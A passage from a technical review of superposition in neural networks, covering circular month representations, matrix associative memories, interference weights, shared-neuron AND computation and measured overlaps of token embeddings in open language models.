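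This is consistent with the earlier floor on the error of linear readouts, σ²(N − d), because that floor assumes uncorrelated features. In Shi and colleagues' general formula, the error depends on the covariance of the features and can fall to zero when they vary in few enough ways. Real text only partly meets this condition. A moderate number of components captures much of the variation in which words appear together, and the rest causes ordinary interference.

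Prieto and colleagues expect two conditions to push even a ReLU network towards the principal-component solution: a tight bottleneck, where d is much smaller than N, and weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires each stored feature to have a squared length of about 1, so the sum for N features is about N. In the principal-component solution, the sum is only d, however many features there are. For 10,000 features in 200 dimensions, the sum is about 10,000 with ReLU filtering and 200 with the principal-component solution.

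### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used words as features. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after discarding common ones such as prepositions. Each input covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and had a 1 for every word that appeared and a 0 for every other word. They trained the reconstruction network from the previous section, in versions with and without the ReLU, on about 1.6 million of these inputs and tested it on another 180,000. The experimenters know every feature exactly, as in the toy models, but the correlations come from human writing.

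With 200 dimensions, the ReLU network's word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The science cluster had separate regions for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters weakened as the layer widened to 800 dimensions, but came back at that width when the researchers added weight decay. They judged this from two-dimensional maps that place words with similar directions near each other, and three ways of drawing the maps gave similar results. The maps show grouping well but distort distances, so we can't use them to measure how large the overlaps are.

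A word can appear near related words on the map even if the network has stored it poorly. Words with an R² below 0.3 also formed clusters, although the network hadn't given them enough capacity to be recovered individually.

The helpful overlap between features is visible in individual words. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network rebuilt almost none of it. On ordinary text, the R² for "Beatles" and for the band members' surnames was above 0.5. In 81% of the test inputs that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words brought its reading closer to 1. "Christmas" is more common and reached 0.2 alone, and context also improved it in 81% of cases. For the pressure unit "mbar", which appears alongside words like "barometric", context helped every time.

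The ReLU is still needed because the words that usually accompany "Beatles" can appear without it. In those cases, a negative bias and the ReLU keep the reading for "Beatles" low. A high reading for such a word is therefore partly an inference from context, which suits a network trained to lower its average reconstruction error. But the bias and ReLU also make the network miss the word in unusual surroundings, so the reading would be a poor way to detect it there.

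Prieto and colleagues tested how many words need the nonlinearity by trying to recover each word from an 800-dimensional layer with a linear decoder. Using a threshold of 0.5, they classed the 522 most frequent words as linearly recoverable and 4,073 others as recoverable only with a nonlinear decoder. The 522 can include words that don't rely on helpful overlap, because a linear decoder also works for a common word that has a dimension almost to itself. Longer stretches of text made the network's output easier to reproduce linearly. Although they contain more words, fewer principal components account for 95% of the variation.

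The clusters and circles also appeared with a second collection of web text and in a two-layer transformer with 768 dimensions. The transformer had to report which of 16,000 words had already occurred in a passage. Its architecture is closer to a language model's, but the task still tests recall.

### Why months form a circle

The months of the year are correlated around a cycle. In the Wikipedia data, January appears more often with December and February than with August. Principal component analysis turns this pattern into a circle, in these steps:

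1. Suppose that the covariance of two months depends only on how many months apart they are. Call it C(t) for a separation of t. Each row of the 12 × 12 covariance table is then the row above it, shifted by one place.
2. Multiply this table by a wave with one cycle a year, which has the value cos(30°b) for month b. Entry a of the result is the sum of C(t) cos(30°(a + t)) over the twelve separations. Because C(t) = C(−t), the sine terms cancel, leaving cos(30°a) multiplied by λ = Σ C(t) cos(30°t). The table has returned the same wave, rescaled.
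3. A pattern that the covariance table only rescales is a principal component, and λ is the variance along it. The wave sin(30°b) has the same λ, so the two come as a pair.
4. Faster waves are also principal components, but they have less variance if correlation falls smoothly with separation. With covariances of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 at separations of 0, 1 and 2, and zero beyond, λ is 2.07 for one cycle a year and 1.3 for two.
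5. A layer that keeps the first pair gives month a a direction proportional to (cos 30°a, sin 30°a). The twelve directions end on a circle, 30 degrees apart and in calendar order.

A flat pattern, with all months equal, has an even larger λ of 2.4 in this example. It only adds the same vector to every month's direction, so subtracting the average direction removes it.

A circle of months is compatible with linear features because each month still has one fixed direction, and the activation for a text that mentions December and January is still the sum of their two directions. In two dimensions, neighbouring months overlap too much to be read separately, but a wider layer also keeps some of the faster waves, which distinguish each month from its neighbours. If the layer keeps all twelve patterns, the months' directions are perpendicular and no longer form a circle.

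Prieto and colleagues followed this change in networks with 12 artificial features correlated around a cycle. Below six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as the linear one did. From six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to filter out the negative interference. With 12 dimensions, it gave each feature its own dimension.

In the Wikipedia network with a ReLU and 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months also formed a circle when projected onto their first two principal components. No two months were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98. Seasonal words had directions close to those of their months, so "December" raised the decoded value of "Christmas". When a text listed every month, the twelve contributions nearly cancelled, and "Christmas" was not falsely decoded. As the layer widened,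 the months became nearly perpendicular at a width where the rarer Roman numerals still lay along an ordered curve.

### The same circle in word embeddings

The argument depends only on co-occurrence counts, so it should apply to other models that learn from them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of it for word embeddings, which represent each word as a single vector learned from the words that appear near it. The paper also reports finding the predicted circle in embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and a similar one inside a large language model.

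Karkada and colleagues then deleted all the co-occurrences between months from the statistics of a 25,000-word vocabulary. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order (they left out May, which is also a verb). Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, so the months could get their order from co-occurring with these words. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Karkada and colleagues explain that the variance of a pattern shared by thousands of words grows with the number of words, so deleting 144 entries barely disturbs it. Two directions can therefore be close even if their features never occur together, as long as both features occur with the same other features.

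The assumption in step 1 is only approximately true. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) tested it on a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. The separation between two months alone explained most of the variation in how strongly they were associated (R² = 0.87). The months' predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled month names, and the typical step around the circle was 31 degrees, close to the predicted 30. The paper also extends the theory to other symmetries. For the major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, the theory predicts two interleaved circles, and the chord embeddings matched this prediction with a cosine of 0.98.

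### What a small angle can mean

A small angle between two feature directions therefore doesn't by itself show that a layer has run out of room. In the Wikipedia networks, the width of the layer affected how much the directions overlapped, but the statistics of the text determined which words had similar directions. When features are independent and equally important, the best arrangement makes their directions as perpendicular as possible. When features are correlated, the predicted arrangement depends on the width, the training penalty and how often each feature occurs. Prieto and colleagues don't yet have a full mathematical account of when overlap helps and when the network filters it out.

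Ordered shapes can also come from the task. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one large US city to another, and showed it each pair only once, so no two cities tended to occur together. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted to, with an R² of 0.98, and plotting those coordinates produced a map. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the coordinate directions, and to 22% when they removed only those directions.

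A second network added whole numbers and gave the remainder after division by 113. It placed the numbers on circles because it used the sines and cosines of angles to add them. Accuracy was 94% when only the directions containing these circles were kept, and 3% when they were removed. Prieto and colleagues call such quantities value-coding features, and they call features such as whether a word occurs presence-coding. They tell the two cases apart by comparing the shape with the input statistics. The circle of months matches how often months appear together, while the map and the number circles match nothing in those statistics.

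## Storing associations and computing with overlapping directions

A network's activations change with every input, but its weights stay fixed once training ends, so lasting knowledge, such as which city is the capital of France, must be in the weights. A weight matrix can store an association by mapping one direction to another, and one matrix can hold many overlapping associations, much as one activation vector holds many overlapping features.

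### A matrix as a memory

The outer product yxᵀ is a matrix that maps the unit vector x to the vector y. Its entry in row a and column b is entry a of y times entry b of x. For x = (0.8, 0.6) and y = (0.6, −0.8), the rows are (0.48, 0.36) and (−0.64, −0.48). Multiplying this matrix by x gives y, and multiplying it by (−0.6, 0.8), which is perpendicular to x, gives (0, 0). For any query vector q, the result is y scaled by the dot product x · q.

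To store N pairs, we add up their outer products:

W = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + y_N x_Nᵀ.

A query with the stored input xⱼ then returns

Wxⱼ = yⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ yᵢ (xᵢ · xⱼ).

The first term is the right output. The sum is interference from the other pairs, and it is zero if all the inputs are perpendicular to each other, which is possible for at most d inputs.

With N = 10,000 stored pairs of random unit vectors and d = 1,000, two inputs typically overlap by about 0.03, so the query returns the right output plus a little of each of the 9,999 wrong ones. These wrong contributions add up to a vector of length about √(N/d) ≈ 3.2, while the right output has length 1. The returned vector is therefore mostly noise, and its cosine with the right output is about 0.3.

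A later layer can still find the answer by taking the dot product of the returned vector with each of the 10,000 possible outputs. The right output scores 1 plus some noise. Each noise term is the product of an overlap between two inputs and an overlap between two outputs, so its standard deviation is 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d. The sum of N such terms has a standard deviation of √N/d = 0.1. Wrong outputs score about 0, with slightly more noise. The highest of the 9,999 wrong scores is typically about 0.4, well below the right output's score of about 1.

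The highest of N random scores lies roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. It reaches the right answer's score of 1 when

N = d² / (2 ln N).

This is about 46,000 pairs for d = 1,000 and 3.3 million for d = 10,000. The capacity of the matrix grows in proportion to its number of weights, d², apart from a logarithmic factor.

No other way of setting 8-bit weights could store more than about 11 times as much information as this one. Specifying which of N outputs goes with each of N inputs takes N log₂ N bits, and d² weights with b bits each can hold at most bd² bits. At the limit above, N log₂ N equals 0.72d², so the matrix stores about 0.7 bits per weight, compared with a maximum of 8.

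A layer's activations can hold exponentially many features because only a few are active at once, but every pair stored in a matrix adds interference to every query. If the query is a sum of k stored inputs, the noise grows to √(kN)/d. In the example, k = 20 gives noise of 0.45, enough for many wrong outputs to score higher than the right ones.

*MeMo* (Zanzotto, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of memory to 1972 papers by Kohonen and Anderson. Hopfield's 1982 network uses a similar sum but pairs each pattern with itself, so it can recover the original from a damaged copy.

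MeMo is a language model that stores text directly in such matrices. In its simplest form, it pairs every sequence of four tokens with the token that follows. After storing "He enrolled in the mathematics and physics teaching diploma program", it returns "physics" for the query "in the mathematics and". It also returns "physics" for "in the mathematics or", with a weight of 0.75, because three of the four tokens match. Overlap between inputs thus produces useful generalization as well as noise.

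Zanzotto and colleagues note that researchers often use the same idea to explain how the neuron layers of transformers store information, and that it has inspired methods for editing facts in trained models. MeMo can't confirm this explanation, because its designers built the memory in rather than finding it in a trained network.

### Weights that exist only because of overlap

To read a circuit from a d × d weight matrix W, a researcher needs to know how strongly each feature in one layer drives each feature in the next. If feature j has the direction wⱼ and the next layer reads feature i along rᵢ, the effective weight between them is rᵢ · Wwⱼ. With N features in each layer, there are N² effective weights, but W has only d² entries. When N is larger than d, the network can't set all the effective weights independently.

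In the memory example, the table of effective weights has 10,000 intended entries near 1 and almost 100 million unintended entries with a typical size of about 0.1. If the memory also held a weaker association with a weight of 0.3, about 300,000 of the unintended entries would be at least as large.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these accidental entries interference weights and study them in the reconstruction network of Elhage and colleagues. The network's task is to copy each feature to itself, so the intended weights are the diagonal entries of WᵀW, and the off-diagonal entries are mostly interference weights.

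They trained two such networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, starting from different random weights. The intended weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) had found a similar pattern in the weights between features and output tokens in a one-layer language model.

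The size of a weight is often not enough to show whether it is intended, though agreement between two networks can help. In the language model, intended and interference weights overlapped in size for a feature that responds to base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a toy network that had to compute a more complicated circuit, with 128 features in 16 dimensions.

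A more principled test removes one effective weight at a time and measures how much the network's loss rises. Removing an interference weight should leave the loss unchanged or lower it. However, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features would require 10¹⁴ tests. Olah and colleagues therefore compared measures that need less computation, such as a weight's average effect on its target. They judged each measure by how much of the useful weights' total effect on the loss it kept, and found the results promising in toy networks.

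Another option is to trace only the features active on one particular input, which leaves out most interference weights. The resulting attribution graph explains one output rather than the model's general behaviour. Olah and colleagues say they studied these graphs mainly to avoid interference weights.

Interference weights still affect what the network does, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that researchers can ignore interference weights when studying whether a model is aligned, but they aren't fully convinced. They describe all their claims as preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in them.

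A sum of outer products also fails to describe some shared weights correctly. Suppose two features lie in opposite directions along one dimension and the network must double both. A single weight of 2 does this, but adding a separate outer product for each feature would give a weight of 2 × 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 4, twice the correct value.

### Absolute values with too few neurons

The matrices above carry stored features from one layer to the next. Computing a new feature, such as whether two others are both present, usually also needs a nonlinear step. Elhage and colleagues tested whether neurons can share this computation by training a small network to output the absolute value of each input feature. The features were sparse, with nonzero values from −1 to 1.

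The simplest way to compute a feature's absolute value uses two neurons, because |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f). With three features and six neurons, the network learned exactly this solution. With 100 features of declining importance and only 40 neurons, each neuron represented one feature when features were often active, but when features were sparse, neurons represented several, and the network approximated the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. The neurons for the most important features tended to remain dedicated to them.

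One arrangement reduces the error in one output but increases it in the other. A shared neuron receives 2f₁ − ½f₂ and contributes to the first output with a weight of ½ and to the second with a weight of 2. If f₁ = 0 and f₂ = −1, the neuron's value is ½, so it contributes the correct 1 to the second output and an error of ¼ to the first. If f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0, its value is 2, so it contributes the correct 1 to the first output but an error of 4 to the second. Another neuron then pushes the second output below zero, and a ReLU on that output sets it to zero.

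Elhage and colleagues couldn't use the loss to measure how much extra computation the sharing allowed, because changing the sparsity also changes the difficulty of the task.

### Every AND from shared random neurons

One neuron can compute whether two on-off features are both active, since ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Giving every pair among N features its own neuron would take N(N − 1)/2 neurons, or about 50 million for 10,000 features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that far fewer neurons are enough when only a few features are active at once.

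In their construction, each neuron connects to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it outputs a positive number only when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of two features, we average the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both.

For example, take 10,000 features, at most three of them active, and 10,000 neurons that each connect to any given feature with a probability of 0.1. A pair then shares about 100 neurons. With three features active, the average output of those neurons depends on how many of the pair are among them:

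- If both are active, every shared neuron outputs at least 1. The third active feature connects to a tenth of them and adds 1 to each, so the average is about 1.1.
- If only one is active, each shared neuron outputs the number of the other two active features that it connects to. The average is about 0.2.
- If neither is active, a shared neuron outputs something only if it connects to at least two of the three active features. The average is about 0.03.

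A threshold of 0.5 separates the first case from the others, and averaging over 100 neurons makes mistakes rare. The layer makes all 50 million ANDs readable with 10,000 neurons instead of one per AND.

Hänni and colleagues proved that for a fixed k and error tolerance, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log N. But Shi and colleagues point out that the power is 8, and that log₂⁸ N is about 25 billion for a million features. The bound therefore describes how the number of neurons grows with N but gives no practical estimate of how many are needed.

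That result assumes that each input feature arrives as a separate number. If the inputs are in superposition, each neuron also adds up the readout errors of all the features it connects to, and the construction needs a width of about √N, up to logarithmic factors. Errors would also build up over several layers, so for deep networks Hänni and colleagues alternate the AND layers with layers that reduce the errors in the feature values. They sketch a proof that, for a fixed k, a width of about N^(2/3) is then enough on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

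Even an untrained layer with random weights can make these ANDs readable. In one example, the weights are drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and there are no biases. For a chosen pair of features, some neurons have weights of the same sign for both, and the rest have weights of opposite signs. When only these two features are active, the same-sign neurons output 0.80 on average and the others 0.33. When only one feature is active, both groups average 0.40. The difference between the two averages therefore indicates whether both features are active. Hänni and colleagues prove that a suitably scaled version of this method works for every pair if the layer is wide enough.

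So a probe can find the AND of two features in a network that never learned to compute it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why probes in language models detect arbitrary combinations, such as whether exactly one of two unrelated statements is true. A successful probe of this kind is weak evidence that the model uses the combination.

### Why requested outputs cost more

A later layer usually needs only some of the possible ANDs, such as "French" with "cooking", and the network's weights must specify which. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how wide a network must be to do this. In their problem, a request is an ordered list of Q pairs, and the network must output the AND of each pair in that order. The same architecture must handle any such list, with only its weights changing.

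Adler and Shavit find a lower limit on the width d by counting, as we did for the memory. Q different pairs can appear in Q! orders, and each order needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(Q!) bits, which is roughly Q log₂ Q. A fixed number of d × d matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight can store a number of bits proportional to d², so d must grow at least as fast as √(Q log Q). They also prove that allowing errors on a fixed fraction of the relevant inputs, up to just under half, doesn't change this growth rate.

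For Q = 10,000 outputs, log₂(Q!) is about 118,000 bits, so a network with one square matrix of 8-bit weights needs at least 122 dimensions. For a million outputs, the minimum rises to about 1,520 dimensions, or 12 times as many. The width needed only to store the outputs as sparse features grows with ln Q, which rises by half over the same range. Storage might still need more dimensions than the counting limit at these sizes, because the constants differ, but the number needed for computing grows much faster.

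Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches the limit, with a width of about √Q log Q. When each input appears in few of the requested ANDs, they assign a random set of neurons to each AND and connect both of its inputs to every neuron in the set. With a bias of −1, the set responds fully only when both inputs are active. The sets overlap, so other ANDs cause weak responses, which the next layer removes by averaging over each set and applying a threshold. Inputs that appear in many ANDs would interfere with too many sets, so Adler and Shavit give them their own random codes, as Hänni and colleagues do.

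The output is exact when at most two inputs are active, and it can feed another layer of the same kind without accumulating errors. Allowing up to k active inputs multiplies the width by a factor that grows exponentially with k.

A memory could also solve this problem by storing the correct output for every input, but N features taken two at a time give about N²/2 inputs. Adler and Shavit estimate that memorizing them would take on the order of N neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, while their construction needs about √Q log Q.

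The all-pairs result is consistent with the counting limit, even though it makes about N²/2 ANDs readable with a width of only √N. It always computes the same set of ANDs, so its neurons don't need to encode which ones were requested. The information about which ANDs a later layer uses is in the readouts, which the neuron count doesn't include. Shi and colleagues add that the lower limit applies to an architecture that must handle every request, and that a network for one particular function can be much smaller.

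### Does training find such solutions?

These constructions show what weights could do, but gradient descent might not find them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1, a task that seemed to need 100 neurons.

The obvious solution gives 50 of the 100 features a neuron each and ignores the other 50. When an ignored feature is active, it is positive half the time, and the square of a positive value averages 1/3, so its mean squared error is 1/6. Averaged over all 100 features, the error is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network had a lower error on sparse inputs, which Braun and colleagues took as a sign that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

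Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trace the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network first placed the 100 features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection then carried this activation past the neurons to the output, where fixed readouts recovered the features with some interference. The training target was f + ReLU(f), so the neurons had to supply

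ReLU(f) + Mf,

where M is a matrix that corrects for the interference between the random directions. The task therefore included a linear part that its designers hadn't intended.

Bhagat and colleagues removed the random directions and set M directly. With M at zero, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. A network trained with a nonzero M fell back to that level as soon as they continued its training without M. The advantage grew with the size of M's entries until their standard deviation reached about 0.03, close to the typical overlap in 1,000 dimensions. Weights built by hand from M alone also beat 0.0833, but by less than the trained network did. This strongly suggests that M caused the advantage, but they couldn't fully explain how the network used M. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs.

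In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the unintended term and changed the loss instead. The network still learned only half of the 100 features when trained with squared error, but it learned all of them about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error.

The fourth-power loss weights large errors more heavily than squared loss does. An error of 1 on one feature and 0 on another gives a loss of 1 in both cases. An error of 0.7 on both features gives 0.98 with squares but only 0.48 with fourth powers, so spreading the error reduces the loss much more. Every exponent tested from 2.5 to 8 led to evenly spread error. Under the fourth-power loss, the best solution without sharing had about 26 times the loss of the trained network.

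Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the network does this. Each feature strongly excites a set of 5 to 7 neurons and slightly inhibits the others, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output weights nearly invert this code. To test the explanation, they took the activity that one feature produced in its own set of neurons and placed it on another feature's set. The network's largest output switched to the second feature for every pair they tested.

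Once we know which neurons belong to each set, we can rebuild most of the network from three numbers: one weight inside the sets, one outside them, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network has 1.13 times the loss of the original. Replacing the learned sets with well-spread artificial ones works about as well, giving 1.12 times the original loss, so the particular sets found in training are not special. The remaining gap comes from variations in the weights that are only partly understood.

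The code resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, but it is less accurate. According to Shi and colleagues, the network's outputs rise only about 0.81 times as fast as the true values. The network underestimates active features to limit how much they leak into inactive ones.

Squared error doesn't always prevent sharing, since Elhage and colleagues used it for their absolute-value network. The difference may be because their network had biases and a ReLU on its output, which could remove some of the interference, while the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had neither. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) also found shared neurons in two-layer networks trained on ANDs of pairs. The signs of the learned weights matched the scheme in which each requested AND has its own set of neurons. Shi and colleagues know of no proof that gradient descent will reach any of these constructions.

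## Angles measured in trained language models

Token vectors are the easiest place to look for nearly orthogonal directions in a trained language model. Every token has its own vector and the full list of tokens is known, whereas nobody has a list of the model's features. Meta's Llama 2 7B (2023) has 32,000 tokens and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular.

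Each token has an embedding and an output vector, which is its row of the unembedding matrix. Some models, especially small ones, tie the two by using one matrix for both.

### Token embeddings in 45 models

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) computes the cosine between every pair of token embeddings in each of 45 open models. It summarizes each model with ε, the mean of the model's cosines plus two standard deviations, which is meant to separate accidental overlaps from meaningful similarity.

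The models fall into two groups. In 31 of them, ε is below 0.1 and the cosines cluster tightly around zero. In the other 14, ε is above 0.2 and the average cosine is far from zero, typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Most of the second group are narrow, and nearly all tie their embeddings and output vectors. Tying doesn't fully explain the split, since a few tied models are in the first group and some untied ones are in the second.

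The table shows some of Guha's values. For random directions, the same statistic is 2/√d, which the last column gives for comparison.

| Model | d | ε | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7,168 | 0.059 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2,048 | 0.210 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 0.398 | 0.033 |
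| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | 0.999 | 0.036 |

Even in the first group, the embeddings don't look entirely random. The average cosine between pairs is slightly above zero, and large positive cosines are more common than large negative ones. Many of the closest pairs are variants of one word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Words with related meanings, such as "cat" and "dog", are less close. In untied models, most tokens have an embedding and an output vector that are nearly perpendicular, so a result about the embedding matrix may not hold for the output matrix, or vice versa.

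Guha also finds that wider models in the first group tend to have a smaller ε. Chance alone would produce this trend, because random overlaps shrink as d grows. The trend therefore need not mean, as Guha suggests it might, that larger models store fewer directions than they could, which makes readout more reliable. In Llama 3.1 405B, the widest model, ε is 3.1 times the value for random directions, compared with 1.4 times in Phi 2, one of the narrowest.

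### Do trained embeddings pack better than chance?

Guha concludes that training packs embeddings far more tightly than random placement could. For a baseline, Guha repeatedly drew sets of random directions, recorded the smallest maximum overlap in any set, and fitted the Johnson–Lindenstrauss formula to the results. This gave N = exp(dε²/3.03), where N is the number of directions, d is the number of dimensions, and ε is the maximum overlap. For Llama 2 7B, with ε = 0.0645, the formula allows only 277 directions, but the model has 32,000 tokens.

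The formula and Guha's ε are not directly comparable, because the formula concerns the largest overlap in a set, while many pairs exceed ε. The 32,000 tokens form 512 million pairs, and about 2.3% of a bell curve lies more than two standard deviations above its mean, so about 12 million pairs would exceed ε.

The same test gives an impossible result for random directions. For 32,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the mean plus two standard deviations is 0.031, and at that value the formula allows fewer than four directions. The test would therefore imply that these random directions are packed thousands of times more tightly than random directions can be.

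Comparing the same statistic for embeddings and random directions reverses the result. Llama 2 7B's value of 0.0645 is about twice the random value, and in all 31 models of the first group, ε is between 1.4 and 4.5 times the random value. Their embeddings overlap more than random directions do. A fair test of the packing claim would compare the overlap of the closest pair of tokens with the largest overlap between any two of 32,000 random directions, which is about 0.088 according to Guha's fit.

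Guha's other experiment does measure largest overlaps. It started with up to 32,000 random vectors in up to 4,096 dimensions and adjusted them to reduce the largest overlaps. The results fit

N = d × exp(dε²/1.29)

with an average error of about 8%. The factor of d makes sense, since d directions need no overlap at all. For 8,000 directions in 1,024 dimensions, the formula gives a largest overlap of about 0.051, compared with 0.071 in Luisto's searches.

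This formula describes what one optimization method achieved, and other arrangements fit more directions. For 4,096 dimensions and an overlap of 1/64, the formula gives about 9,000 directions, while the grid design described earlier has 266,240. The formula is therefore not an upper bound on how many directions a model can use, although Guha treats it as one and calls that bound the model's representational capacity.

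The estimates for real models also require a long extrapolation. The formula and a version with three more fitted constants both fit the experiments well, but for Llama 2 7B the first gives about 2.2 billion directions and the second gives 40 million. In 8,192 dimensions, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 multiplies the estimated capacity by almost a million. Guha warns that the absolute values are unreliable, and that an ε measured on embeddings is only hypothesized to apply to a model's features.

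### Overlaps and the loss of larger models

As language models grow, their loss falls along a smooth curve. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose that overlapping directions explain much of this curve. They trained the reconstruction network of Elhage and colleagues on up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others, and adjusted the weight decay to control how many features the network kept.

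When the network kept only about as many features as it had dimensions, most of the loss came from the features it dropped. The effect of extra width then depended on how common those features were. For example, if the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2, doubling the width should reduce the loss by only 13%.

When the network kept every feature, the loss came mainly from interference. The squared overlaps of well-spread directions average about 1/d, where d is the network's width, so doubling the width should halve the loss. In networks trained with three different patterns of feature frequency, the loss fell as 1/d to the powers 0.89, 1.0 and 1.01. Liu and colleagues expect a power near 1 unless the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls off more steeply than about 1/i^1.5. Token frequencies fall off less steeply, roughly as 1/i.

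To apply this to language models, they treated each token as a feature and its output vector as the feature's direction. They measured four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion weights. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, but they called the data quite noisy and didn't fit a line.

The overlaps should affect the loss in the following way. If interference changes a wrong token's score by x, it multiplies that token's weight in the prediction by eˣ, which is about 1 + x + x²/2 when x is small. Positive and negative values of x roughly cancel across tokens, but the squares add up. Liu and colleagues therefore fitted the models' losses with

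L = C/dᵃ + L₀,

where L₀ covers everything that doesn't depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of text. They used the same C and a for all the models, and a separate L₀ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and test dataset. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models imply 0.88 ± 0.06.

These exponents are close to the predicted 1, but the cause is uncertain. Wider models in these families also have more layers, and Liu and colleagues can't separate the effects of width and depth. They cite an earlier theory that also predicts a loss proportional to 1/d, but because many noisy parameters do the same task and their errors average out. They think that theory applies mainly to models with more parameters than the task needs.

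The overlaps are weak evidence about training, because random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/d. Some of the models can't follow this pattern closely. For any set of cosines with a given ε, as Guha defines it, the mean square is at least ε²/5. The three smallest Qwen2.5 models use the same matrix for input embeddings and output vectors, so Guha's ε values apply to both. The mean squared overlap in these models must therefore be at least 18/d.

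Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are in strong superposition, because they have far more tokens than dimensions and no token's output vector has shrunk to zero. This conclusion depends on treating tokens as features, but the architecture gives every token a vector whether or not the model represents it as a separate feature. For example, the vectors for "cat" and "cats" might share one feature for the animal and differ in another for the plural.

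Suppose a model has 30 features along 30 perpendicular directions, and each token's vector is the sum of three of those directions. The model can then have 4,060 different token vectors, one for each choice of three features, without any superposition of features. The mean squared overlap of these vectors is 0.038, close to the 0.033 predicted by 1/d. The number of tokens and the size of their overlaps therefore can't establish that the underlying features outnumber the dimensions.

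### A shared component raises every cosine

The high average cosines in Guha's second group could come from a single vector that all the embeddings have in common. Suppose that every vector is the sum of a shared part m and an individual part of length 1, and that the individual parts are random. The dot product of two such vectors is then about |m|², and each has a squared length of about |m|² + 1, so their cosine is about

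|m|² / (|m|² + 1).

If m has length 3 and the individual parts have length 1, the cosine of a typical pair is about 9/10, even though the individual parts are nearly perpendicular. Even two vectors with opposite individual parts have a cosine of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Subtracting m from every vector lowers the cosine of a typical pair to about 0 and that of the opposite pair to −1. Average cosines between 0.1 and 0.9, as in Guha's second group, require a shared part only between a third and three times as long as the individual parts.

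Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that the activations of randomly chosen words in the last layer of GPT-2 had an average cosine similarity of about 0.99. In the formula above, this means the shared part is about ten times as long as the individual parts. An uneven spread of directions like this is usually called anisotropy.

Guha takes the high averages as evidence that these models don't use superposition in their embeddings, reasoning that vectors that all point roughly the same way can't be told apart as directions. The earlier example from Garg and colleagues is a counterexample to this reasoning, because dot products can read every feature even though the feature directions have cosines of about 0.9.

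The shared part of the output vectors doesn't affect the model's predictions, because adding the same vector to all of them changes every token's score by the same amount, and the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. In a tied model, the same change would also alter the inputs. Guha's cosines are uncentred, so they include the shared part. Repeating the measurement after subtracting each model's average embedding would show whether the two groups differ in anything else.

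Centring can itself distort the angles between vectors. Two vectors always point in opposite directions once their average is subtracted, and N centred vectors of equal length have an average pairwise cosine of −1/(N − 1), so the method needs many vectors. The average also depends on the sample. If nine in ten texts are in French, the average contains nine tenths of the French direction. Subtracting it leaves one tenth of that direction in the French texts and adds minus nine tenths to the others.

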